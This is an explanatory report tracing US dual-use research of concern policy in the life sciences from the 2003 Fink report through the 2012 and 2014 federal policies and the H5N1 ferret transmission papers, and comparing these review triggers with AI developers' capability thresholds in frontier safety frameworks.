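# Dual-use research of concern policies and the origins of capability triggers for AI review

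## What a review trigger is and how biology and AI use one

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious and widespread harm. The United States has had rules for identifying it since 2012. That year, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* required federal agencies to review the unclassified biology they funded or conducted. A project met the policy's criteria if it involved one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and was meant or could be expected to produce one of seven kinds of dangerous result, such as a germ that spreads more easily.

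Companies that build the most capable AI systems now follow similar rules, called frontier safety frameworks. In these published policies, a company names certain dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and states what it will do once one of its models has them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued its first framework in September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

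Rules for biological research and for AI both use review triggers. A review trigger is a stated condition that, once met, requires someone to review a project or system or to add safeguards. US officials had one for biological research eleven years before Anthropic had one for AI, and biological weapons are among the dangers that AI developers test for. The AI rules may have come from the biological ones, or people facing a similar problem may have reached a similar answer independently.

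### Terms from biology

Dual-use research is research done for legitimate purposes whose results could also do harm. The National Institutes of Health's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a set of answers for researchers, acknowledges that much of the life sciences fits this description. A rule requiring review of all dual-use research would therefore cover a large part of biology.

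DURC is the much smaller subset of dual-use research that officials wanted to catch, and they defined it with three conditions. First, people must be able to reasonably anticipate, on current understanding, that the work will yield something open to misuse, so a remote possibility is not enough. Second, the misuse must be direct, which presumably excludes a basic finding that would take years of further work to turn into a weapon. Third, the threat must be significant, with broad potential consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, and two competent reviewers could read them differently. NIH told researchers that work designated as DURC is often vitally important and could still be done and published, with the institution responsible for making misuse less likely.

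The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function broadly, as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations happen constantly in nature, and scientists also induce them. The policy dispute concerns gain-of-function research in a narrower sense, the small part of this work that makes potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service warns that a study could make a virus more virulent or transmissible without aiming to. A review trigger that depended only on the scientist's intent would miss those cases.

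Gain-of-function research and DURC overlap but are not the same. Making a virus more transmissible is a gain of function and also falls under one of the seven DURC categories. Rebuilding an extinct virus falls under another, although it may not give the virus any new abilities.

Select agents are pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer US law regulates. There are 63, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us*, including the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox and the toxin ricin. Laboratories that hold them must register (230 entities had done so in 2024), and the FBI vets each person who works with them. All 15 agents on the DURC list are select agents. The select agent regulations cover who holds the material and how securely, but, as NIH pointed out, they do not apply to research information. Officials wrote the DURC policies to address that gap, because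 a scientist could comply with all of the regulations and still publish instructions for making a dangerous agent.

### Containment levels and experiment categories

A biosafety level (BSL) is one of four grades of laboratory containment, described in *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness agency. BSL-1 laboratories handle agents not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults, and they need no special equipment. BSL-2 laboratories handle moderate-risk agents and have eye-wash stations and doors that close and lock themselves. BSL-3 is for agents that may travel through the air and kill people who inhale them. Staff work in biosafety cabinets or other sealed enclosures, and air flows from the corridor into the laboratory. BSL-4 is for life-threatening agents that spread easily by aerosol in a laboratory and have no vaccine or treatment.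 Workers either handle everything inside sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives anthrax and plague bacteria as typical BSL-3 organisms, and the Ebola and smallpox viruses as typical of BSL-4.

An institution's biosafety committee or safety professionals choose the biosafety level after considering the organism, the planned procedures and whether vaccines or treatments exist. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which defines the levels, is advisory. But it acknowledges that some people use it as a regulation, and some federal agencies require adherence to it for certain grants.

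Biosafety levels and DURC rules deal with different problems. Researchers choose a biosafety level to contain an organism they already have. A DURC reviewer considers what a planned experiment may produce and what others could do with the result. For example, a team might propose to make the plague bacterium resistant to a standard antibiotic. A good BSL-3 laboratory may keep the new strain from infecting anyone, but physical containment can't keep the method from spreading once the team publishes it.

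Officials also separated accidents from deliberate misuse. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) left accidental exposure to existing biosafety rules and reserved DURC oversight for results that someone could intentionally use to cause harm. In *U.S. Government Policy Regarding Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*, Hebbeler, a White House science official, made the same distinction for gain-of-function studies. One concern was whether the information could help someone make and release a dangerous pathogen, and the other was whether the engineered pathogen could infect a worker or escape. The same experiment can raise both concerns. The two kinds of oversight also overlap a little in practice, because a biosafety committee reviews planned procedures in advance and an agency may require stronger containment as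 one of its safeguards for DURC.

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, quotes Anthropic's statement that it modeled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on biosafety levels. On its face, the statement is about containment grades. Reading it as an admission that AI triggers come from DURC policy would confuse biosafety levels with that policy.

### The parts of a trigger

Any review trigger has six parts: the thing reviewed, the scope, the category, the degree of expectation or proof, the person or body that decides, and the action that follows. The table shows these parts for a DURC rule and for a capability threshold, which is a stated level of AI model ability that triggers further review or safeguards.

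The biological column combines the 2012 policy with its 2014 companion, which gave universities and other research institutions parallel duties. The AI column follows the Carnegie Endowment primer's worked example, which was composed for clarity and not copied from any one company. The example is an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place.

| Part | DURC rule | AI capability threshold |
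| --- | --- | --- |
| Thing reviewed | A research project, proposed or under way. | An AI model. |
| Scope | Work with any of 15 listed agents and toxins, at federal agencies or at institutions that receive federal money for life-science research. | The models of any developer that adopts the commitment or that a regulator holds to it. |
| Category | Seven kinds of experimental result, such as a change in the species a pathogen can infect. | A kind of dangerous ability, in this case advising someone on making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. |
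| Expectation or proof | The project produces the result, aims to produce it, or "is reasonably anticipated to produce" it. | Tests indicate that the model could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of success, or that it is getting close. |
| Who decides | The investigator flags the project, a committee at the institution judges it, and the funding agency approves the safeguards. | The developer, on the basis of testing, unless a regulator takes on the job. |
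| What follows | A plan to reduce the risk. If no plan is adequate, the agency may refuse or end funding. | Safeguards against users who seek the advice and against theft of the model. A developer that cannot provide them does not deploy or even store the model. |

In biology, any enhancement of a listed pathogen's transmissibility matches a DURC category, however slight the enhancement, and reviewers assess its seriousness afterwards. Hebbeler described the process as three questions asked in order: does the research involve a listed agent, does it aim at a listed effect, and does it meet the definition of DURC? A project can match on agent and effect and still fall short of the definition. AI developers, by contrast, tend to include seriousness in the threshold. In 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, graded its models from "low" to "critical" in each of four risk categories. It could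 not release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, or continue developing one that still scored "critical".

Biology and AI differ in the evidence available for a review. A DURC reviewer usually has to predict the outcome of an experiment that nobody has done. An AI developer can test a model that already exists, but the primer's account of the testing suggests that this advantage is limited. Nobody can run the ideal test, which would give reasonably talented people without relevant expertise some basic equipment and the AI model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Developers could set laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material, but such studies are slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 were simpler, such as sets of questions about chemistry and biology.

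Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through a weapons project, so a low score is fairly reassuring, but a high score proves little by itself. A model may also fail a test and then show the ability when someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools. Or it may pass because it memorized similar problems in training. Some developers allow for this by acting when tests suggest that the ability is near, so they too rely on forecasts. Biological review did not rely only on forecasts either, since agencies under the 2012 policy also reviewed progress reports, which could describe a dangerous result that had already occurred.

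In both systems, the first judgment is made by someone with a stake in the answer, either an investigator who wants to run the experiment or a company that wants to release the model. A funding agency can hold the investigator to account by withholding money. A company that has made a voluntary commitment need not answer to anyone, though the primer's author hoped that such commitments would grow into regulation.

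A trigger's consequence can change while the rest of it stays much the same. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the seven categories from the 2012 policy nearly word for word but drops the agent list. Research now loses all federal funding if it has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven results and the potential for significant harm to society. The earlier policy called for a plan instead.

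AI frameworks vary on this point too. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic commits to certain protections at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds whatever its competitors do. Anthropic lists other measures as industry-wide recommendations, which it will try to advance but does not promise to carry out alone.

### What would count as descent

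An AI trigger descends from the biological rules if the people who wrote it took all or part of it from those rules. It was invented independently if they would have written much the same trigger had the DURC policies never existed. Four kinds of evidence could point to descent, and the biological policies provide examples of each because they plainly descend from one another.

The clearest evidence of borrowing is an acknowledgment in the text. In a footnote to the 2012 policy, the drafters acknowledged that they had derived their definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) from that of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use biology. Such an acknowledgment establishes that they borrowed, but not how much, and authors sometimes cite a respected source for a rule they worked out on other grounds.

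Copied wording can show that one policy drew on another, even if nobody acknowledges it. The 2012 and 2026 policies both cover research that alters the "host range or tropism" of an agent, meaning the species or the tissues it infects. Specialists share a vocabulary, so one common term proves little, but a long run of identical text is strong evidence of copying. Shared authorship is weaker evidence. If someone who had worked on DURC policy later helped draft an AI framework, they could have carried the idea across, but we would still need evidence that they did.

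Shared peculiarities may be the best evidence that one policy borrowed from another, because the problem itself does not require them. The 2012 policy put resistance to treatment and the ability to evade detection into a single category. It could as easily have separated them, since one concerns curing a disease and the other finding it. The same pairing appears in 2026, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The equivalent in an AI framework would be a grouping or exemption that makes sense for pathogens but little sense for software.

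General similarities are much weaker evidence that DURC policy influenced AI commitments. The officials behind the 2012 policy wanted to reduce misuse while disturbing legitimate research as little as possible. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives nearly the same reason for if-then commitments, which avoid imposing costly safeguards on models that pose no such risk. People with that aim are likely to name the dangers in advance and act when one appears, whether or not they have heard of DURC. An AI developer's concern about biological weapons is equally weak evidence, since the weapons are frightening enough for a developer to list them without following an earlier policy.

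Independent invention is harder to demonstrate. The best evidence would be a record showing that the policy's writers derived the rule from the problem itself or from another model, such as safety practice in another industry. A policy's failure to mention DURC would be weak evidence, because policy writers seldom list everything they have read. Some parts of a trigger may also be borrowed and others invented. For example, a company could take the idea of graded safeguards from biology laboratories and work out its own categories, tests and consequences.

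## 2001 to 2011: How the list of experiments of concern was drawn up

The seven categories in the 2012 policy began as a list released in October 2003 by a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. According to Harris's *Dual Use Biotechnology Research* (2007), the National Academy of Sciences began considering such a committee in the summer of 2001, partly because of an Australian experiment with mousepox virus. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, made the committee seem more urgently needed. It first met in April 2002, chaired by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (National Research Council, 2004), is usually called the Fink report.

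### Gaps in the existing rules

American biologists already worked under two sets of rules. The NIH Guidelines, issued in 1976, covered the safety of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. From 1996, the select agent laws required anyone involved in transferring a listed agent to register with the government. After the anthrax letters, Congress extended registration to possession and use, and required background checks.

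The National Research Council's Fink committee thought these rules could protect laboratory workers and make theft somewhat harder. But no national or international body was responsible for reviewing planned experiments and judging whether their potential for misuse outweighed their benefits. Tighter security could not replace such a review because, as the committee pointed out, a knowledgeable person could obtain almost any select agent, except possibly smallpox, outside a laboratory.

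A few kinds of experiment did require advance review, as Elisa Harris and John Steinbruner of the University of Maryland described in *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2003). Under the new select agent regulations, the health secretary had to approve any genetic engineering experiment that could make a select agent more lethal or resistant to known drugs. The NIH Guidelines also required national review before anyone gave a microbe a drug resistance that could undermine treatment. Harris and Steinbruner thought these rules covered a very narrow part of the relevant research.

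Meanwhile, relevant research was growing fast. NIH's bioterrorism funding rose from $53 million in fiscal year 2001 to a requested $1.9 billion for 2007. The Fink committee expected biodefense to pose the hardest dual-use problems, because people who design defenses often have to study how an attack would work.

### Three disputed papers

In February 2001 the Australian team reported that it had accidentally made a mousepox virus much deadlier. The researchers had modified the virus to control wild mice by making them infertile. Instead, it killed 60 percent of infected mice, even in a strain that normally resists the disease, and it killed vaccinated mice too. Mousepox is no danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would show terrorists how to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Some thought the journal should have cut the methods or rejected the paper.

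The journal's reviewers had raised no concerns about misuse, and its editor-in-chief stood by publication after the outcry. The National Research Council committee agreed with him. It argued that most of the technical information was already in print and that scientists needed the warning to prepare treatments. The committee also thought that earlier studies made the increase in virulence predictable, though it found the failure of vaccination somewhat surprising. This is a problem for any trigger based on expected results, because a reviewer who read the Australian proposal might have foreseen a deadlier virus but probably not one that could overcome a vaccine.

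The second dispute concerned poliovirus. In 2002 researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had built an infectious poliovirus from commercially available materials, without a natural sample. Representative Dave Weldon introduced a resolution, which did not pass, criticizing the journal for publishing the work, and the genome scientist Craig Venter called the research "irresponsible". The Fink committee was less worried, because virologists had long regarded the result as a foregone conclusion and the committee thought the process too laborious to offer a terrorist any advantage. The argument about labor was soon out of date. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007), the poliovirus project took three years, but in 2003 another group built a virus of similar size in two weeks.

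Also in 2002, a University of Pennsylvania team compared a smallpox protein with its counterpart in vaccinia, the mild virus used as smallpox vaccine. Both proteins disable part of the complement system, one of the body's immune defenses, but the smallpox protein was nearly a hundred times more active against human complement. Some readers might see this as a clue to making vaccinia dangerous. The journal ran an accompanying commentary whose author thought it very unlikely that vaccinia with the smallpox protein would be nearly as dangerous as smallpox. The Fink committee saw more potential for misuse in this paper and the mousepox paper than in the poliovirus work, but it didn't conclude that the journals should have rejected either one.

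### The seven experiments of concern

The committee proposed that informed scientists and medical experts review seven classes of experiment before anyone carried them out, or at least before anyone published them in full. These were experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. give a microbe resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe cause disease;
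4. make a pathogen more transmissible;
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
6. help an agent evade diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Some classes of experiments resembled natural changes that had led to pandemics such as the 1918 influenza, and others came from the history of biological warfare programs. The committee limited the list to microbes and their products, and to work that was already feasible or soon would be. It expected later reviewers to widen the list.

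Much of the list was already familiar to specialists. The Fink report discusses an earlier scheme by the researchers Nixdorff and Bender, who had identified four contentious kinds of work: transferring antibiotic resistance, changing how the immune system recognizes a microbe, making a microbe hardier in the environment, and transferring the ability to cause disease. The federal health and agriculture departments had also asked scientists whether other experiments, such as those that increase virulence, create new routes of transmission or change host range, needed more oversight on safety grounds. The committee mainly gathered such concerns into one list and attached a review process to it.

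That process would use existing institutions. About 400 organizations had biosafety committees registered with NIH to review recombinant DNA work. A researcher would indicate on the usual form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes, and the biosafety committee would weigh the project's benefits against its dangers. The committee could clear the project or refer it to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, NIH's national review body for such work. The hardest cases might go to the NIH director, who could refuse permission. The Fink committee wanted the review to apply to universities, government laboratories and businesses, whoever paid for the work.

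The committee did not want a list of forbidden experiments. The experiments most open to misuse might also be the ones that public health and defense needed, so a ban without careful assessment could leave the country less able to protect itself. The committee also thought the judgments were too qualitative, and varied too much from case to case, for regulators to define inappropriate research in advance. It wanted scientists and journals, not the government, to review papers before publication. Under this system of self-governance, NIH would still be able to stop an experiment.

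The Fink committee modeled its approach on the recombinant DNA rules. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the safety of manipulating DNA from different species, and the following year NIH issued guidelines that at first prohibited six types of experiment. Laboratories then used the technique for years without a reported case of disease from a recombinant microbe, and NIH replaced the prohibitions with graded review, mostly by local committees. The Fink committee admired how the rules had changed with the perceived risk.

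The analogy is weaker for misuse than for accidents. If gene splicing were prone to causing outbreaks, years of routine work would probably have revealed it. Years without a biological attack are much weaker evidence that published research is safe, because an attacker may not have tried yet.

Biosafety committees were also an uncertain basis for review. In 2004 a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, reported that scores of biotechnology companies had no committee registered with NIH, and that many university committees never met or gave blanket approvals. David Relman of Stanford University told a National Research Council meeting in 2006 that committee members had not learned how to think about the misuse of science. Harris objected that the NIH Guidelines had no legal force and bound only institutions that received NIH money for recombinant DNA research. The Fink committee knew that NIH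 would have to rewrite the guidelines to cover everyone else, but rewriting them would not by itself have given them legal force.

### Lists of pathogens, measures of danger, and a combination

Experts had still not agreed on how to define dual-use research in April 2007, when *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007) surveyed the options for Congress. Some institutions relied on a list of pathogens, often the select agents. Some experts wanted general criteria that would apply to any pathogen, or asked whether the work had immediate implications for weapons. The Fink report's classes of experiment were another option, and Shea suggested that a policy could combine named pathogens with broader criteria.

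Researchers and inspectors can check a list quickly. But Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues (2007), in the University of Maryland proposal *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, called the existing lists "at once too inclusive and not inclusive enough". The select agent list included anthrax, which can be deadly but generally does not spread from person to person. Until October 2005 it omitted the 1918 influenza strain, which had killed 20 to 40 million people. No list could include a pathogen that nobody had yet made, and a list of human threats would not cover mousepox. The poliovirus team had also shown that someone might acquire a controlled virus without handling a sample of it.

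The Maryland group therefore looked for a measure of danger that did not depend on a pathogen's name. It imagined a chart with transmissibility on one axis and virulence on the other. Smallpox historically killed about 30 percent of patients, and in some outbreaks each patient infected two or three other people. The 1918 influenza killed about 4 percent, but most influenza viruses spread more easily than smallpox. Bands across the chart would mark degrees of danger to society, and an arrow would show how a research technique could change a pathogen. If the technique might move the pathogen into a higher band, the researchers would need the level of review assigned to that band.

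Such a rule could cover unlisted and new pathogens and exempt low-risk work on notorious ones. However, the chart compares pathogens under fixed conditions, including the available treatments, so a strain that resisted the standard antibiotic might have the same position as the original despite being much harder to treat. Reviewers would also have struggled to apply the chart. Steinbruner and colleagues admitted that the scientific literature lacked agreed measurements even for the best-known pathogens, and that predicting the effect of a proposed experiment would be harder still.

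They kept the chart as a guide to judgment and wrote their working rules as a table of agents and activities. Making a select agent resistant to a vaccine was an activity of extreme concern and needed approval from a new international body. Making a select agent or one of its close relatives more virulent was of moderate concern and went to a national authority. The same change in an unlisted, unrelated microbe was of potential concern, and a local committee would review it.

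The Maryland table would have covered the mousepox experiment. Mousepox virus belongs to the same family as smallpox virus, so it counted as a relative of a listed agent. The table named some laboratory techniques as well as results, and the Australian team used one of those techniques, so the project would have gone to national review whatever the team expected to find. The poliovirus work would have gone to a local committee. The table had no entry for evading detection, so work that helped an unlisted microbe evade detection could have escaped review unless it matched another entry. A project that made a microbe far more virulent would have received only local review if the microbe was neither listed nor related to a listed agent.

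Unlike the Fink committee, the Maryland group wanted legally binding rules, licenses for scientists and laboratories, and worldwide coverage. It commissioned a survey of American papers from 2000 to mid-2005 to estimate the burden of such a system. Less than 1 percent of the publications on bacteria, viruses or prions described work that the system would have covered, and only 12 facilities would have dealt solely with the international body. These figures are rough, and probably low for local review, because the search left out some categories of work on unlisted agents. The main obstacle was political, since governments would have had to create an international authority with power over individual experiments. Steinbruner and colleagues conceded that the arrangement had no close precedent.

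### The NSABB's definition of DURC

The Fink committee had also proposed a national advisory board, partly to keep the seven classes up to date. The Bush administration chartered the NSABB in March 2004, with up to 25 voting members from outside the federal government and nonvoting members from the agencies. The board could only advise, and it did not meet until the end of June 2005. Later that year the health secretary consulted it about a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The members unanimously supported publication, with an accompanying editorial on the security implications.

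British funders moved faster on grant applications. In September 2005 three of them, including the Medical Research Council, announced that applicants would have to consider whether others could misuse their research. According to Harris, the Medical Research Council appeared to be using the Fink committee's seven classes for this.

The NSABB approved draft criteria in July 2006 and included them in a proposed oversight framework in June 2007. It defined DURC as research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to pose a threat, which is similar to the definition later used in the 2012 policy.

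In the definition, "reasonably anticipated" applies to what the research will produce. The NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* uses the phrase in the accompanying questions for reviewers, where it applies to the likelihood that someone could use the information to cause harm. Reviewers therefore have to predict both the results of the research and what other people might do with them. The NSABB acknowledged that the answer would be subjective.

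Information could count as "directly misapplied" even if an attacker would have to combine it with something else. In that case, the reviewer should ask whether the other information or technology was already available. The NSABB also told reviewers to consider how much skill the misuse would take, and whether it could happen soon or only in the distant future. For example, it thought that a way to make seasonal influenza as deadly as the 1918 strain would probably be DURC, while standard laboratory studies of virulence probably would not. Unlike the 2012 policy, the definition did not require the threat to be significant, though the NSABB explained that it meant threats to populations, not individuals.

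The NSABB also revised the Fink committee's seven classes. It merged four of them into two and added two new ones, so the total was still seven.

| Fink committee, 2003 | NSABB, 2007 | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or the effectiveness of an immunization | Broadened to all forms of immunity, but only where the work has no clinical or agricultural justification. |
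| Confer resistance to antibiotics or antivirals | Confer resistance to useful preventive or therapeutic measures, or help an agent evade detection | Merged with the detection class and broadened to other measures, such as herbicides. |
| Increase virulence | Enhance the harmful consequences of an agent or toxin | Broadened, and extended to toxins. |
| Increase transmissibility | Increase stability, transmissibility or the ability to disseminate an agent or toxin | Merged with parts of the weaponization class. |
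| Alter host range | Alter host range or tropism | Nearly unchanged. The Fink committee had mentioned tropism in its explanation. |
| Evade diagnosis or detection | No separate category | Merged with resistance to treatment. |
| Enable weaponization | No separate category | The term dropped out. Stability and dissemination went into the transmissibility category. |
| No equivalent | Enhance the susceptibility of a host population | Added. |
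| No separate class | Generate a novel pathogen or toxin, or reconstitute an eradicated or extinct agent | Added, although the Fink committee had listed the synthesis of smallpox under weaponization. |

The NSABB dropped the term "weaponization" because biologists understood it differently. The 1918 influenza paper probably influenced the new category for extinct agents, since the NSABB had reviewed that work and gave it as an example. The category for host susceptibility shifted the focus from the microbe to the host by covering work that could weaken a whole population's defenses even if the pathogen stayed the same.

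The Fink committee had kept drug resistance and evading detection separate. The NSABB paired them in its 2007 framework, and the pairing reappears in the policies of 2012 and 2026. The later categories therefore trace back to the Fink report only through that framework.

The two lists also had different uses. For the Fink committee, any experiment in one of its classes required review. The NSABB judged projects by its definition of DURC and used its categories to show reviewers where to look hardest, so a project could qualify as DURC without fitting any category. The NSABB also described its categories in terms of what the results could enable, not only as experiments. That wording suits the smallpox protein study better, because the study revealed something about virulence without creating a more dangerous virus.

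A definition this open could cover dangers that nobody had listed, but it relied heavily on the judgment of whoever applied it. The NSABB's working group on oversight proposed that individual researchers make the first assessment of their own projects. Harris thought this a step back from the Fink committee's plan, because researchers want their work to proceed and few have the security expertise to recognize misuse. The Association of American Universities and other organizations, by contrast, worried that researchers would be too cautious (AAU 2008). They complained that the framework recommended penalties without making clear what counted as compliance, so investigators might abandon useful research for fear of liability or report far too much of it as DURC. Federal officials did not turn the NSABB's definition and categories into policy until 2012, when they added the agent list.

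## 2012 to 2014: The two DURC policies and how their trigger works

### The bird flu papers

In the fall of 2011 the NSABB reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed 59 percent of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. NIH had funded both projects. Each group had produced H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to judge how influenza might spread among people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread this way between mammals.

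The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They acknowledged that a shortage of concrete examples had hampered earlier attempts to define DURC, and said they now had "a potent, real-world example".

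The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) accepted the advice and passed it on to the authors and journals, who did not have to follow it. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on December 20, officials were also working on a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them. They were already developing a new policy for overseeing such research. The NSABB later attributed that policy partly to the urgency of the H5N1 discussions.

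On January 20, 2012, the authors and other H5N1 researchers announced a 60-day pause on research that made highly pathogenic bird flu viruses more transmissible in mammals, and on all experiments with H5N1 strains that could already spread between ferrets. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention agreed to observe the pause in the research they conducted or funded.

At a World Health Organization meeting about the papers in February, the authors clarified their results and experts discussed unpublished data. Both research groups then revised their papers. The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that this time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had made some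 scientific clarifications.

The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations they described did not appear to yield a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. These members expected the papers' details to improve the monitoring of flu viruses in birds and mammals. They also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding information useful to public health.

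The six dissenters concluded from Fouchier's data that the modified viruses did spread between ferrets and appeared to be as pathogenic as their parent strain. They also doubted that health agencies could use the results soon, because H5N1 might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain in real time. The 18 voting members disagreed about how dangerous the viruses were even though they all had the finished papers.

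In April, NIH Director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board's new advice (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins*). Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had done its own review.

By the time the NSABB saw these papers, the viruses already existed, and officials could influence only what the researchers published. The board wanted agencies to identify such problems early in a project and called the new federal policy an important first step. The government launched that policy one day before the board announced its reversal, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

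### The agents and the effects

The 2012 *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern*, dated March 29, is only four pages long. Officials gave it two purposes: to reduce risks where appropriate, and to collect information for a later version. Each agency had to go through its current and proposed projects and pick out those that involved any of 15 agents and toxins:

- eight viruses: highly pathogenic avian influenza virus, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, Ebola virus, Marburg virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus, rinderpest virus, and variola major and variola minor, which cause the two forms of smallpox;
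- six bacteria: *Bacillus anthracis* (anthrax), *Yersinia pestis* (plague), *Francisella tularensis* (tularemia), *Burkholderia mallei* (glanders), *Burkholderia pseudomallei* (melioidosis) and toxin-producing strains of *Clostridium botulinum* (botulism);
- one toxin, botulinum neurotoxin.

Officials chose these agents from the longer select agent list because they thought them the most open to deliberate misuse, with the most potential to cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. They included foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, both livestock diseases, because of the economic criterion.

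A project had to involve a listed agent directly to fall under the policies. NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), a guide to the DURC policies, excluded research that used only genes from a listed agent, research done wholly by computer (in silico), and work on an agent's effect on public health, such as new ways to deliver a vaccine. Strains that the select agent program officially recognized as weakened were also outside the policy, unless a researcher did something to restore or increase their virulence. Botulinum neurotoxin counted as a listed agent in any quantity.

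On this reading, the list would have excluded all three disputed papers from 2001 and 2002, because mousepox virus and poliovirus are not on it and the study of the smallpox protein did not use the smallpox virus itself.

If a project did involve a listed agent, the agency checked it against seven categories of experiment. A project fell into one of them if it:

1. made the agent or toxin more harmful;
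2. disrupted immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
3. made it resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helped it evade detection;
4. made it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. altered its host range or tropism;
6. made a host population more susceptible to it;
7. generated or reconstituted a listed agent or toxin that was eradicated or extinct.

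These categories are close to the NSABB's from 2007, but the NSABB had meant its list only as a guide. Under the 2012 policy, agencies had no duty to examine a project that fell outside the categories. Officials also narrowed the last category. The NSABB's version included the creation of novel pathogens, but the 2012 version covers only listed agents that have died out (in practice smallpox, rinderpest and the 1918 influenza), so it would not have covered a project to design an entirely new virus.

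Only the category on immunity makes an exception for the purpose of the work. A team with a sound clinical reason to study how a pathogen defeats a vaccine could argue that its project did not match the category, but a team that increased a pathogen's transmissibility would have to wait until later in the review to justify its work.

The policy covered a project that "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" one of these effects. "Aims" refers to the researchers' goal, which would have been enough to bring in the H5N1 studies. "Reasonably anticipated" covers a result that the team does not want but an informed reviewer would expect. "Produces" requires no forecast. If a team working on a listed virus unexpectedly made it deadlier, the project would come into scope as soon as the result was known. Agencies therefore had to read progress reports as well as proposals.

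### In scope, but not necessarily DURC

A project that matches an agent and an effect is in scope, but reviewers must still decide whether it meets the definition of DURC. For example, a small gain in the stability of a listed bacterium matches the fourth category, but reviewers might see no way for anyone to do serious harm with it.

To help with this judgment, NIH's guide includes the NSABB's questions about how much skill someone would need to misuse the information and how soon they could do it. Reviewers should also consider whether the information is new, whether it applies to microbes that are easier to obtain, and whether existing drugs or vaccines would limit the damage. NIH did not expect reviewers to be experts in national security, but it thought scientists were well placed to judge how readily someone could misuse a result.

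In July 2015, officials trained institutions using a fictional project on the tularemia bacterium, which NIH and ASPR's *A Case Study Approach to the Institutional DURC Oversight Policy* (2015) divides into three experiments. One examines how certain proteins affect infection, using a form of the bacterium that the policy does not cover, so the review ends at the agent list. Another examines the same question in a covered form but is not expected to have any of the seven effects, so the review ends there. In the remaining experiment, the researchers alter the covered form to help it survive and multiply in infected cells. This matches the categories on harmfulness and immunity, and the reviewers conclude that it is DURC.

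Unfortunately, the training case has no experiment that involves a listed agent and a listed effect but falls short of DURC. Reviewers have to rely most on judgment when deciding whether an experiment that meets both criteria is DURC.

The distinction had practical consequences, which became clearer when the government extended the system to universities and other institutions. The U.S. government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) uses the same agents, effects and definition, and attaches different duties to each finding:

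| Finding | What the institution has to do |
| --- | --- |
| No listed agent | Nothing, unless the project later involves one. |
| Listed agent, but no listed effect | Nothing further for now. The lead researcher must watch for an effect as the work goes on. |
| Listed agent and listed effect, but not DURC | Notify the funding agency within 30 days and explain which effect applies. No risk mitigation plan is necessary. |
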